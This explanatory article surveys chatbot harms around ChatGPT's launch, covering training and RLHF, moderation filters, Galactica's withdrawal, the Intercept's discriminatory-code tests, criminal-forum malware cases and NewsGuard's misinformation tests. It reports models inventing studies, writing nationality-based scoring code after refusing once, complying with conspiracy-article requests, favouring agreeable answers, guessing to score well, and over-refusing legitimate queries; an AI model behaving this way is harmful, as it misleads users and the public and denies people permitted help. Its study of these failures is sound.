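# Chatbots and misinformation, hate speech and malicious code: the documented harms and what was expected once the novelty faded

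## What protections did chatbots have when they reached the public?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The chatbots that became widely used from late 2022 run on large language models, programs trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The American company OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, and Microsoft and Google released rivals within months. People use chatbots to look things up, draft text and program. Chatbots have also stated falsehoods as fact, produced hateful text and helped people write malicious code.

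Complaints about harmful output can increase because there is more of it, or because more people use the product and look for its faults. Criticism and harm therefore need separate counts, both starting from the protections OpenAI had in place on launch day. OpenAI had warnings from other companies' releases. Microsoft had withdrawn its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 over racist posts, and Meta had taken down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, about two weeks before ChatGPT came out.

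### Three harms, asked for and not

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model makes up a false statement and presents it as fact without being asked to.

Hate speech is text that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a race or religion. Its boundaries are hard to define, but OpenAI had to define them to build a filter. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put threats and calls for violence against a group in the most severe class and derogatory stereotypes in a milder one. They excluded neutral mentions of a group and hateful words quoted in order to comment on them.

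Malicious code is software written to break into, damage or steal from computers.

Chatbots produce some of this output unprompted and some because a user wanted it. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) surveyed 21 risks for the AI laboratory DeepMind in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They classed false information that a model gives out by itself under "misinformation harms", and disinformation campaigns and code for viruses under "malicious uses". *The AI risk repository* (2024), a later database of AI risks, used this scheme as its starting point. The distinction matters for protection because a chatbot can refuse a harmful request, but a user who asks for a short biography and gets an invented one has made no harmful request.

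A model can produce hate speech unprompted, by repeating a stereotype, or on request, by writing a tirade. It nearly always writes malicious code because a user asked for it, but it can also write insecure code unprompted, with vulnerabilities that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) told developers to document this weakness because prevention cannot always eliminate the possibility of harm.

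### How a chatbot is made

Developers begin by training a model on text, mostly from the internet. In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive explained that the model responds to a request by predicting the next likely word, then the word after that, and so on. This training does not score answers for truth, so the model can learn to repeat misconceptions that are common in the text.

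*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because they hold a false belief. The best model of the time answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The questions were designed to draw out false answers, so the 58% figure doesn't measure everyday accuracy. The trend with size matters more, because it meant that making models bigger would not solve the problem on its own.

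Models also pick up prejudice from their training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, stated that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases". OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) acknowledged that the company had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic material out of the training text less aggressively than it might have. Learning to write useful programs also teaches a model much of what it needs to write malicious code.

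Cleaner text would have helped with hate more than with falsehood. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model fitted well to text without a single error will still produce errors. (A model that always answered "I don't know" would escape, but it would be a useless model of language.) Their proof compares writing statements with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must then also write badly:

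$$\text{writing error} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{sorting error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. Both corrections are small in the cases of interest. For example, no pattern predicts people's birthdays, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model at this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

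Next, people show the model what a good answer looks like. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using a method it later reused for ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. For ChatGPT, the trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

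The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$, so that the preferred answer $y_w$ to a prompt $x$ scores higher than the rejected answer $y_l$. In this scheme the chance that a person prefers $y_w$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

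where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally the company adjusted the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the version that had learned by imitation. All this took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3's original training had used.

Training on human ratings worked fairly well. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But this training rewards the answers raters prefer, and they sometimes prefer false ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on how reliable people find these models, lists raters' preference for answers that agree with them among the causes of hallucination. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. For example, when asked why it is important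 to eat socks after meditating, it suggested several reasons.

When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without the instruction, and when instructed to be toxic, InstructGPT produced much more toxic text than GPT-3. OpenAI had trained it to prioritize helpfulness to the user. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that, in most cases, they followed instructions even when doing so could lead to harm. The researchers left refusals to later work and warned that models that follow instructions better are easier to misuse.

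### What OpenAI had learned from GPT-3

OpenAI had been watching for misuse since GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reported that people on public forums were discussing misuse, but that the company had found no direct misuse there. A year later, the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported few experiments and no successful deployments on forums where people trade disinformation tactics, malware and fraud. Discussion of misuse was correlated with media coverage of the technology. Because state-backed groups do not plan in the open, OpenAI asked professional threat analysts about them, and the analysts had seen no discernible change. The paper predicted that this would change once models became more consistent and easier to steer, and RLHF did make them easier to steer.

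In June 2020 OpenAI began to give developers access to its models through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Its rules and detection tools were aimed in particular at misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a sister model for writing code. By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of purposes. It gave spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies as examples that had not featured as prominently in its early risk assessments.

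As a safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output, because past influence operations had used people to write long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies. The company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

This account shows that OpenAI's forecasts of misuse were poor guides to the misuse that turned up. It does not show that influence operations were rare, since a skilled operator takes more trouble to hide than someone selling dubious medicines. The figure of "hundreds" cannot be turned into a rate of harm, because OpenAI gave no number of users and no breakdown by type, and said only that it was looking into ways to share statistics. The two examples also differ in reach, since medical spam goes to strangers while a racist roleplay may be seen only by the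 user.

The API also had controls suited to paying developers. OpenAI started with a small group, reviewed what each customer planned to build and limited how much each could generate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on Codex, had proposed similar controls to prevent malicious use. People using a public chatbot don't submit plans for review, and OpenAI said its lessons were most relevant to models offered through an API.

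### ChatGPT's protections on 30 November 2022

ChatGPT was trained to refuse some requests, a protection that InstructGPT had lacked. OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that it had "made efforts to make the model refuse inappropriate requests". A trained refusal can stop a request whose wording shows the harm, such as one for a racist joke, a fake news story or a virus. It works badly when the harm depends on how the output is used. Ouyang and colleagues had made this point when explaining why they put refusals off, noting that toxic text can be used to train a toxicity detector. Similarly, the same code can be used for an attack or a security test. Refusals were unreliable even when the harm was plain. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, and that a slight change of phrasing could change an answer. Its example of the second problem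 was a harmless factual question, but refusals came from the same sort of training and had no more reliable basis.

Against falsehoods that nobody had requested, ChatGPT had only the general effect of its training. OpenAI illustrated the progress with a question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to come. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506. Still, the first limitation in the launch post was that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix:

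- Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to consult. The reward model stood in for people's preferences, and people can prefer a wrong answer.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
- Imitation misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows and the human demonstrator knows other things. If the demonstrator gives a date from memory and the model has never learned that date, the lesson it takes away is to produce a date.

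Later work is largely consistent with these reasons and adds one that OpenAI did not list. Kalai and colleagues observed that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore outscores an equally able model that expresses uncertainty, and developers compete on those scores.

The Moderation API was a separate classifier that OpenAI used to warn about or block certain content. Markov, Zhang and colleagues announced it in August 2022 in *New and improved content moderation tooling*. It checked for sexual, hateful and violent content and for the promotion of self-harm, but had no category for false statements or malicious code. It therefore covered only one of the three harms, hate speech, and provided no second barrier if a request for malware got past the model's own refusal.

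Even hate speech was hard to filter, because hateful text was so scarce in the traffic the filter was built on. In a random sample from OpenAI's services, 0.17% of texts were hateful. At that rate, a filter that caught every hateful text and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would still flag about six harmless texts for each hateful one. The real filter was good for its day. On a public test set it scored 0.80 for hateful content, where 1 is perfect and both misses and false alarms lower the score. Perspective, an established filter for online comments, scored 0.69, though the labels on that test set followed OpenAI's definitions.

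The filter sometimes flagged harmless mentions of the groups it was meant to protect. Earlier versions classed the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team reduced such errors with artificial training examples but could not eliminate them, and Markov and colleagues warned that the word "gay" might still raise a text's hate score. The filter was also more likely to miss slurs that were misspelled. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested the filter on them. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* later reported better accuracy in those languages. At launch, OpenAI wrote that it expected "some false negatives and positives for now". In *Breakthrough AI tools still rely on old-school moderation techniques*, Albergotti (2022) cited an unnamed source who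 said that OpenAI also used both staff and outsiders to monitor content.

User feedback was supposed to find what the model and the filter let through. People could report bad answers and the filter's mistakes within ChatGPT, and a feedback contest offered up to $500 in API credits. OpenAI particularly wanted reports of harm that could arise in ordinary use, without anyone trying to provoke it. Such reports can improve the next version, but only after a user has received the bad answer. They also depend on users noticing a fault and objecting to it, so they are likely to miss racist jokes that users asked for and invented facts that users believed.

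The last protection to consider is staged release. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and had started GPT-3 and InstructGPT as private betas, so that faults would come to light among a small number of users. It presented ChatGPT as the latest step in the "iterative deployment" of its systems, which was a reasonable description of the sequence of models. But ChatGPT itself did not go to a small group first. The "research preview" was free and open to the public from the first day. According to a press account that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted, the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. Some who knew bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and it reached a million within five days.

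## What went wrong in the first months?

The first case came two weeks before ChatGPT's release, when Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, its model for scientific writing, on 15 November 2022. Meta had tried to reduce false output by training the model on better text, but it took the demo down on 17 November.

### Galactica

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) were wary of the misinformation and stereotypes in unselected text, so they trained their model, Galactica, on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers and only 1% from a general crawl of the web. They also trained it to predict citations, so a researcher could stop anywhere in a text and get a suggested reference.

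Taylor and colleagues knew about hallucination. A model that stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can blend facts together. The team saw a strong case for letting models look things up instead, but left that for later because they wanted to see how well a model could do with its weights alone.

Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, tweeted that a user could type in a text and Galactica would generate a paper with relevant references and formulas. Within hours scientists were posting its mistakes on social media, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in the blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work* (2022). Galactica made up papers, sometimes crediting them to real authors, and wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about the speed of light. Specialists worried about less obvious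 errors, which readers unfamiliar with a subject could miss. Michael Black, a Max Planck Institute director quoted in Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible*, found that the output was wrong or biased every time but "sounded right and authoritative". Researchers writing in The Conversation (*The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*) asked it to explain concepts from their own fields and got the right buzzwords with the wrong details. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, said that 85% of a Wikipedia-style article it generated about him was incorrect, as The Decoder's *Danger to science* reported.

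Critics cited by The Conversation also said that Galactica tended to produce toxic hate speech while declining politically sensitive queries. Vice reported that it filtered out entire categories of research. So the demo apparently had a filter that blocked legitimate questions but let some hateful text through.

Chatbots probably invented papers because they write citations the same way they write everything else, by predicting likely words. A likely author and a likely title can be combined into a citation for a paper that doesn't exist. Kalai and colleagues' proof implies that better training text could not have fixed this.

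Meta thanked the public for its feedback, paused the demo and left the models available to researchers. LeCun complained that people had been "casually misusing" the demo. A year later, in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model launched two weeks before* (2023), Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, said that Galactica was a research project that people had treated as a product, and that Meta withdrew it so that nobody would be misled into using it. She also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training text, but she gave no figures.

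If she was right, Galactica's error rate doesn't explain why Meta withdrew it while ChatGPT, which had the same fault, stayed online. Expectations probably mattered more. Meta had advertised a tool for writing science, where a false reference is a serious failure, while OpenAI listed false answers as the first limitation in its launch post. In February 2023, Meta made researchers apply for access to its Llama model, which LeCun blamed on the "vitriol" over Galactica. Someone leaked the model's weights a week later.

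### ChatGPT's first weeks

The first organised response to ChatGPT's errors came from programmers. In early December 2022, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT. *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (Marcus, 2022) quoted the site's reason: "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". The wrong answers also looked right, and The Intercept, an American news site, reported that moderators found it nearly impossible to separate good code from bad.

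Stack Overflow's trouble came from ordinary use. As far as anyone has shown, the people who posted chatbot answers there had asked for working code and meant no harm. But the answers could mislead readers who had never asked a chatbot for help, and volunteers had to deal with the large number of posts.

Other users looked for faults on purpose. On 4 December Steven Piantadosi, who runs research on computation and language at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a series of short programs that ChatGPT had written at his request. The programs used race, sex or nationality to judge people. The Intercept highlighted one that he had requested to determine whether a person should be tortured. It returned "yes" for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran.

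The site's reporter then ran similar tests. When asked how to determine which air travellers were a security risk, ChatGPT wrote code that raised a traveller's score for being Syrian, Iraqi, Afghan or North Korean, or for having visited those countries. Among the invented passengers in its example, "John Smith", an American who had been to Syria and Iraq, scored 3, while "Ali Mohammad" scored 4 for being a Syrian national. On some attempts ChatGPT refused, saying that such a program would be discriminatory, but it produced the same code when the reporter repeated the request.

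A program that selects Syrians for torture demeans them for belonging to a group, so it meets the definition of hate speech even though it contains no slur. The airport score is closer to discrimination. Both would have been hard for ChatGPT's moderation filter to catch at launch, because OpenAI had built it to recognise hateful prose, and a few lines of code that add points for a nationality don't look much like that. So the main barrier was probably the model's trained refusal, which worked on some attempts and failed on others.

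Piantadosi told the reporter that such outputs reflect the choices of the companies that train the models. OpenAI went on to work on this problem, and on 14 March 2023 it released GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT until then. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), an early version of GPT-4 wrote jokes mocking a disabled Muslim man, while the released version refused. Given a large set of sentence openings from the web, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

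But the report also records two failures that the work had not fixed. When a tester asked for a program that rated attractiveness by gender and race, a request much like Piantadosi's, the released version still supplied one, with a note that the topic was subjective and controversial. When a tester asked for a declaration of hatred for Jews that Twitter would not remove, the released version wrote a politer sentence expressing dislike of them. OpenAI published these examples itself and warned that it had picked them to illustrate problems, so they don't show how often GPT-4 failed.

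### Three cases on criminal forums

Soon after ChatGPT's launch, researchers at the security company Check Point used it to produce every stage of a cyberattack, starting with the deceptive email. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), dated 6 January, examined whether criminals were doing the same. Its analysts searched several large underground hacking forums and described three cases.

- On 21 December 2022 a forum member posted a program for encrypting files and said it was the first he had ever written. Another member remarked that it looked like OpenAI's code, and he confirmed that he had had help. The program had legitimate uses, but someone who repaired its faults could have turned it into ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
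- On 29 December another member showed off a simple program for stealing files. He said that he was using ChatGPT to recreate malware from published descriptions.
- On New Year's Eve a third started a discussion about building an online market for illegal goods with ChatGPT's help. The code he shared looked up the current prices of cryptocurrencies.

Check Point Research judged the tools "pretty basic" and thought it was too early to say whether ChatGPT would become popular on such forums. Most of the new threads in early 2023 about making money with OpenAI's tools were about selling computer-generated art on legitimate sites such as Etsy.

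The analysts examined the first two programs and established what they did, but the only evidence that ChatGPT helped write them is the posters' word, and people on such forums have reasons to boast. The analysts also concluded that many of the criminals using OpenAI's tools had no programming skills at all, but three cases are weak evidence for that. The member with the encryption program does seem to have been a novice programmer, although he was an established seller of stolen data. The member with the file-stealing program was technically capable and had shared malicious tools before, so ChatGPT was at most a convenience for him.

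Check Point sells protection against cyberattacks, so a new kind of attacker is good for its business, which is a reason to be careful with its predictions. Its description of the tools as basic is more credible because it runs against that commercial interest. The company reported no victims in any of the three cases.

Tests that OpenAI commissioned two months later were consistent with these findings. Outside security experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software weaknesses but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. It was more useful for drafting deceptive emails, provided that the user supplied background on the target.

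### NewsGuard's hundred false claims

In January 2023, analysts at NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate the reliability of news sites, tried to make ChatGPT repeat 100 of the 1,131 false claims in circulation listed in the company's proprietary database. Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2023) reported in *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader* that ChatGPT repeated 80 of them.

In most of the published prompts, the analysts asked ChatGPT for a piece of writing that presented the claim as true. The requests included an article about the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, from the perspective of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, a statement in the voice of an anti-vaccine campaigner, and a report for a Russian state outlet. The analysts needed as many as five attempts for some claims. ChatGPT refused other requests, including one for an opinion article in Donald Trump's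 voice about Barack Obama's supposed birth in Kenya.

Brewster and colleagues wanted to know how easily a propagandist could use ChatGPT, and said they were not measuring what an ordinary user would see. They noted that it frequently gave accurate answers when people used it like a search engine. But the test also produced some errors that the prompts had not asked for. An article promoting ivermectin for COVID-19 cited a study in which the drug cut hospital admissions by as much as 83%. The prompt had asked for the false claim but not for a fake study, and NewsGuard could find no study with that result.

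In March, Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster tested GPT-4 on the same 100 claims with the same prompts, and it produced all 100 (*Despite OpenAI’s Promises, the Company’s New AI Tool Produces Misinformation More Frequently*, 2023). GPT-4's articles were generally longer and more convincing than GPT-3.5's. One prompt asked for an article presenting the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting as a staged event. GPT-3.5 wrote a fairly vague article and added that reputable sources had debunked such theories. GPT-4 wrote about twice as much, named the type of rifle, and added no warning.

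NewsGuard counted any answer containing the false claim as misinformation, even if the chatbot went on to debunk it. The rule is strict but defensible for this purpose, because a propagandist can delete a warning at the end. Arvanitis and colleagues counted disclaimers separately and found 51 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for GPT-4. These totals may greatly overstate the drop, because GPT-3.5 declined 20 of the claims, often with a debunking, and the 51 may include those replies. If so, only 31 of its 80 false articles carried a warning, and the share with a warning fell from 39% to 23%.

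### How GPT-4 could be both safer and worse

A week before NewsGuard published its second test, OpenAI announced that in its internal evaluations GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for prohibited content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. These figures can be consistent with the 100 false claims out of 100 that NewsGuard recorded, because the tests measured different things.

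The factuality figure concerned questions to which the user wants a true answer. OpenAI collected real cases that had been flagged as untrue to test whether a new model would avoid false statements. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5. (If the 40% describes the same test, GPT-3.5 got roughly half of these difficult cases right and GPT-4 about two-thirds.) NewsGuard's prompts asked for false articles, so they measured whether the chatbot would do as it was told. A chatbot that answered every factual question correctly and also wrote whatever a user ordered would get full marks on OpenAI's test and produce all 100 of NewsGuard's false claims.

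Greater knowledge can make the second result worse, since a convincing hoax about a real shooting needs real details. Following instructions more closely can also make it worse. The Sandy Hook prompt told the chatbot to leave out countervailing evidence. GPT-3.5 broke that instruction by adding a warning, while GPT-4 followed it. Another prompt asked for a doomsday message from a woman who believed that aliens had contacted her. GPT-3.5 replied that, as a machine learning model, it could not contact extraterrestrials, while GPT-4 wrote the message. GPT-3.5's reply looks more like a failure to understand the task than a safeguard, so some of the restraint that disappeared between January and March may have been incompetence.

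The 82% figure is harder to reconcile, because it did measure compliance, and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited disinformation. The difference is in what the prompts requested. OpenAI gave hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice as examples of what its refusal tests covered. It handled disinformation separately, mainly by having experts probe the model, and it expected GPT-4 to be better than GPT-3 at producing misleading content. Its testers thought GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. A model can therefore refuse far more requests for hateful text or criminal advice and still accept every request for a conspiracy article.

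NewsGuard's result is compatible with OpenAI's figures, but it shows that "82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content" was a misleading description for anyone worried about disinformation. NewsGuard also had no obvious reason to embarrass OpenAI. Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* noted that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also backed NewsGuard. Neither NewsGuard nor OpenAI had measured how often GPT-4 misled people who asked honest questions in ordinary use. NewsGuard's regular audits, which began in 2024, came closer to measuring this by including neutral questions.

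### Demonstrations, misuse and injury

Most of these cases were demonstrations by people looking for faults: Piantadosi, the Intercept reporter, NewsGuard's analysts, OpenAI's testers and the scientists who tried Galactica. They showed what the models could produce, but not how often the models caused harm, because nobody outside the companies could see the many other conversations people were having with them. VentureBeat put ChatGPT's audience at an estimated 100 million people a month within two months of its launch.

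Only the three forum cases involved apparent offenders, and even in those cases the record does not go beyond the code they posted. The clearest case of chatbot output causing trouble for other people was on Stack Overflow, whose users were neither testing the chatbot nor, apparently, trying to hurt anyone.

None of the cases described here includes a documented injury to an identifiable person, such as lost money or a damaged reputation, though some of the texts could have caused one. Galactica credited real scientists with papers they had not written and got most of Marcus's biography wrong. GPT-4's Sandy Hook article named the father of a murdered girl and cited his behaviour as evidence that the shooting was staged. But Marcus recognised the errors about himself, and NewsGuard had requested the article as a test and published it as an example of a falsehood.

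## What was expected to happen once the novelty wore off?

Within a month of ChatGPT's launch, Axios' *Chatbot's doomsday scenario for truth* (2022) described a public response that had gone from "chuckles" to "shivers", with more and more experts worried about a flood of misinformation and spam. The article also gave the reassuring view that earlier waves of automation had brought instability but left society intact.

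### Why criticism might grow

The Axios article comes close to a general argument that people criticise an AI system more once the first excitement has passed. The full argument is a reconstruction, because no one writer stated all four of its premises:

1. Early users share a chatbot's marvels and its odd failures as entertainment.
2. Routine use makes errors costly.
3. More people adopt the tool, including skilled offenders.
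4. The press, courts and regulators react late.

The first weeks were playful. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI, listed what users were showing off, including raps, pick-up lines and a letter in which Santa Claus admitted to a child that he was a sham. It also called some of ChatGPT's output mind-numbingly stupid. A stupid answer to a joke question does no harm, and it can be as much fun to share as a clever one. A year later, The Conversation credited the boom to the chat interface, since the first GPT model dated from 2018 and had not drawn the same attention. But some of the early posts were critical, such as Piantadosi's, which showed programs that judged people by race.

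The evidence that errors become a burden comes mainly from Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers. In its explanation, reproduced by Willison (2022), the site said there were thousands of such answers and that finding the fault in one often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject. Catching a wrong answer therefore took far more effort than producing one, which took almost none. Wadhwa (2022), a technology entrepreneur writing in Fortune, admitted that he hadn't taken warnings about chatbots seriously until his son began using one of OpenAI's models.

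These examples support the argument's premise about cost, but not its claim about timing. Stack Overflow's trouble came in the first week, when the novelty was greatest, and the site blamed people who were trying out ChatGPT. Routine use could also have the opposite effect, if people learn which questions a chatbot handles badly and stop asking them.

Several experts expected more misuse. AI governance researchers Anderljung and Hazell (2023) argued that people would increasingly use AI to cause harm as it became more capable. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point, whose analysts had found the three cases on criminal forums, told Silicon Republic that it was "only a matter of time" before more sophisticated attackers improved their use of AI tools. The same article quoted Immanuel Chavoya of the security company SonicWall, who expected AI to cut the skill needed for an attack "down to a five-year-old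 level". Other security experts doubted that AI would help unskilled attackers that much. According to The Star's *Viral ChatGPT spurs concerns about propaganda and hacking risks* (2023), they stressed that malicious code from ChatGPT was only as good as the user and the questions asked. If they were right, the number of new users matters less than whether skilled criminals find the tool useful.

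The premise about late reactions has the least support. It is wrong about the press, since reporters wrote about Galactica's and ChatGPT's faults within days or weeks. It is plausible about the courts, because a lawsuit usually requires an injured person and the first months produced no documented injury, but none of the launch-era writers made that point.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government founded, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Activity on an issue peaked either when public concern did or in the period just after, so governments may lag behind the public, but not always. The study sorted this activity by decade, which is too coarse to detect a delay of a year or two. Anderljung and Hazell gave a reason for governments to hesitate over AI in particular: restrictions may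 reduce legitimate use more than misuse.

Even if all four premises are true, they are mostly about criticism. A simple way to see this is to write the number of complaints as

$$C = N \times h \times q,$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations, $h$ is the harm rate (the share of conversations with a harmful output) and $q$ is the share of harmful outputs that lead to a complaint. Wider adoption raises $N$. Costlier errors and the arrival of lawyers and regulators raise $q$. Only the skilled offenders give a reason for $h$ to increase. If conversations grew tenfold while the harm rate halved and $q$ stayed the same, complaints would still rise fivefold.

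### Would cheap text mean more propaganda?

Gary Marcus was the most confident of the pessimists. In December 2022 he wrote in Scientific American that language models were "almost certain to flood society with a tidal wave of misinformation" (*AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*).

Marcus's argument was mostly about cost. Russian troll farms had spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 US election, he wrote, while a custom-trained language model now cost less than $500,000 and would soon be cheaper. He cited a 2016 report by the research organisation RAND on Russia's "firehose of falsehood", a style of propaganda that relies on volume and tries to leave people unsure what they can trust. Hallucinations would not hinder such propaganda, because it doesn't need to be accurate or even consistent. An independent researcher had sent him an article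 against COVID-19 vaccines, written by ChatGPT, that cited an invented study in a real medical journal.

In *The long shadow of GPT*, Marcus expected states and extremist groups to mass-produce misinformation "at unprecedented scale" to try to sway elections and public opinion. The Star reported that two of OpenAI's policy researchers, one of whom had since left, were among six people who wrote a study concluding that language models would be useful for propagandists.

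The cost comparison is weaker than it looks because a troll farm's budget pays for a whole campaign, including the accounts and the people who run them, while the $500,000 pays only for a text generator. If writing was a small part of the budget, making it free would not make a campaign much cheaper.

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, made a similar objection in early 2023. He pointed out that a single prolific opponent of COVID-19 vaccines already writes more than most people will ever read. He argued that media coverage and people's own reading habits limit their exposure to such arguments, so a million more articles would make little difference. Articles tailored to particular audiences might help a propagandist somewhat, but human writers already produce those too, and Alexander thought the returns would diminish quickly.

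Alexander took more seriously the idea of chatbots that pose as friends for months and occasionally slip in propaganda. He still expected this to be rare, because people already ignore most strangers who want to argue with them, websites could demand proof that a user is human or charge for accounts, and anyone who discovered that a friend was an advertising bot would be furious with whoever ran it. He guessed that most such bots would promote cryptocurrency scams, and thought that governments and other established institutions would have better propaganda bots than the fringe groups people worried about.

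Unusually, Alexander attached probabilities to his forecasts. He gave a 95% chance that in 2030 fewer than 10% of his readers would report having had a good friend for more than a month who they learned or strongly suspected was a chatbot. He gave an 85% chance that his typical reader would estimate that 5% or less of the Twitter accounts they followed were secretly chatbots. It is good that he wrote these down, but readers can report only the bots they have noticed or suspect, so the most successful deceptions would count in his favour.

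The academic version of the sceptical case came in October 2023. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and supply doesn't. False stories are already plentiful, free and easy to find, yet the average internet user sees very little of them. A small and very active group consumes most of them, and its members tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are available online everywhere, but are more popular in more corrupt countries. (That pattern fits the argument about demand, though in a corrupt country people may simply have better reasons to suspect a conspiracy.)

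Simon and colleagues also doubted that better-written misinformation would matter much. People with image-editing software could already make convincing fakes, but often didn't. AI can also improve reliable news. Because reliable content is so much more common, they estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation. For example, if people see 50 reliable items for every misleading one, a 1% increase in views of reliable items adds as many views as a 50% increase in views of misleading ones.

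They were no more worried about personalised misinformation, because reaching people costs more than writing messages for them, and studies of targeted political advertising had found small effects that depended on context. Simon and Altay later applied the same view to elections in *Generative AI and elections*.

Their argument has limits, some of which they pointed out. Most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with strong news media. They set aside chatbots that form relationships with people as too speculative, so they did not address the case that Alexander took most seriously. They also saw no clear way for users' honest mistakes to spread and become a significant risk to society. Such mistakes had already spread on Stack Overflow, although the damage there was limited to one website. An average can also hide harm in a small group, since it will barely change if only the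 few people who already seek out misinformation become more extreme.

The main disagreement is about whether the spread of propaganda is limited by the supply of text or by readers' attention. Marcus could be right that propagandists would produce far more, even if the sceptics are right that hardly anyone would read it. Settling the disagreement therefore requires measuring who saw AI-written propaganda and whether it changed their minds, as well as counting how much was produced.

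### Which faults would be easier to fix?

People who knew how developers train these models made different forecasts. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected users' ways round ChatGPT's refusals in a post dated 2 December 2022 on GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong. In the discussion of the release, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, argued that it made sense to release ChatGPT even if its protections against harmful requests didn't work. He thought the added harm was low because anyone could already find the same information with a search engine, and ChatGPT made it at most slightly more convenient to get.

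This argument is reasonable for information, but it doesn't obviously apply to work that the chatbot does for the user. Someone who asks for a finished program or fifty versions of a fake news story is saving labour that a search engine wouldn't save them. How far the argument applies therefore depends on how much offenders gain from having the work done.

Christiano considered false answers a much bigger problem than the tricks for getting round refusals, and saw a plausible case for delaying the release until OpenAI had some fix for false answers. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote TruthfulQA, expected developers to find it easier to make refusals reliable enough for practical purposes than to stop a model making things up.

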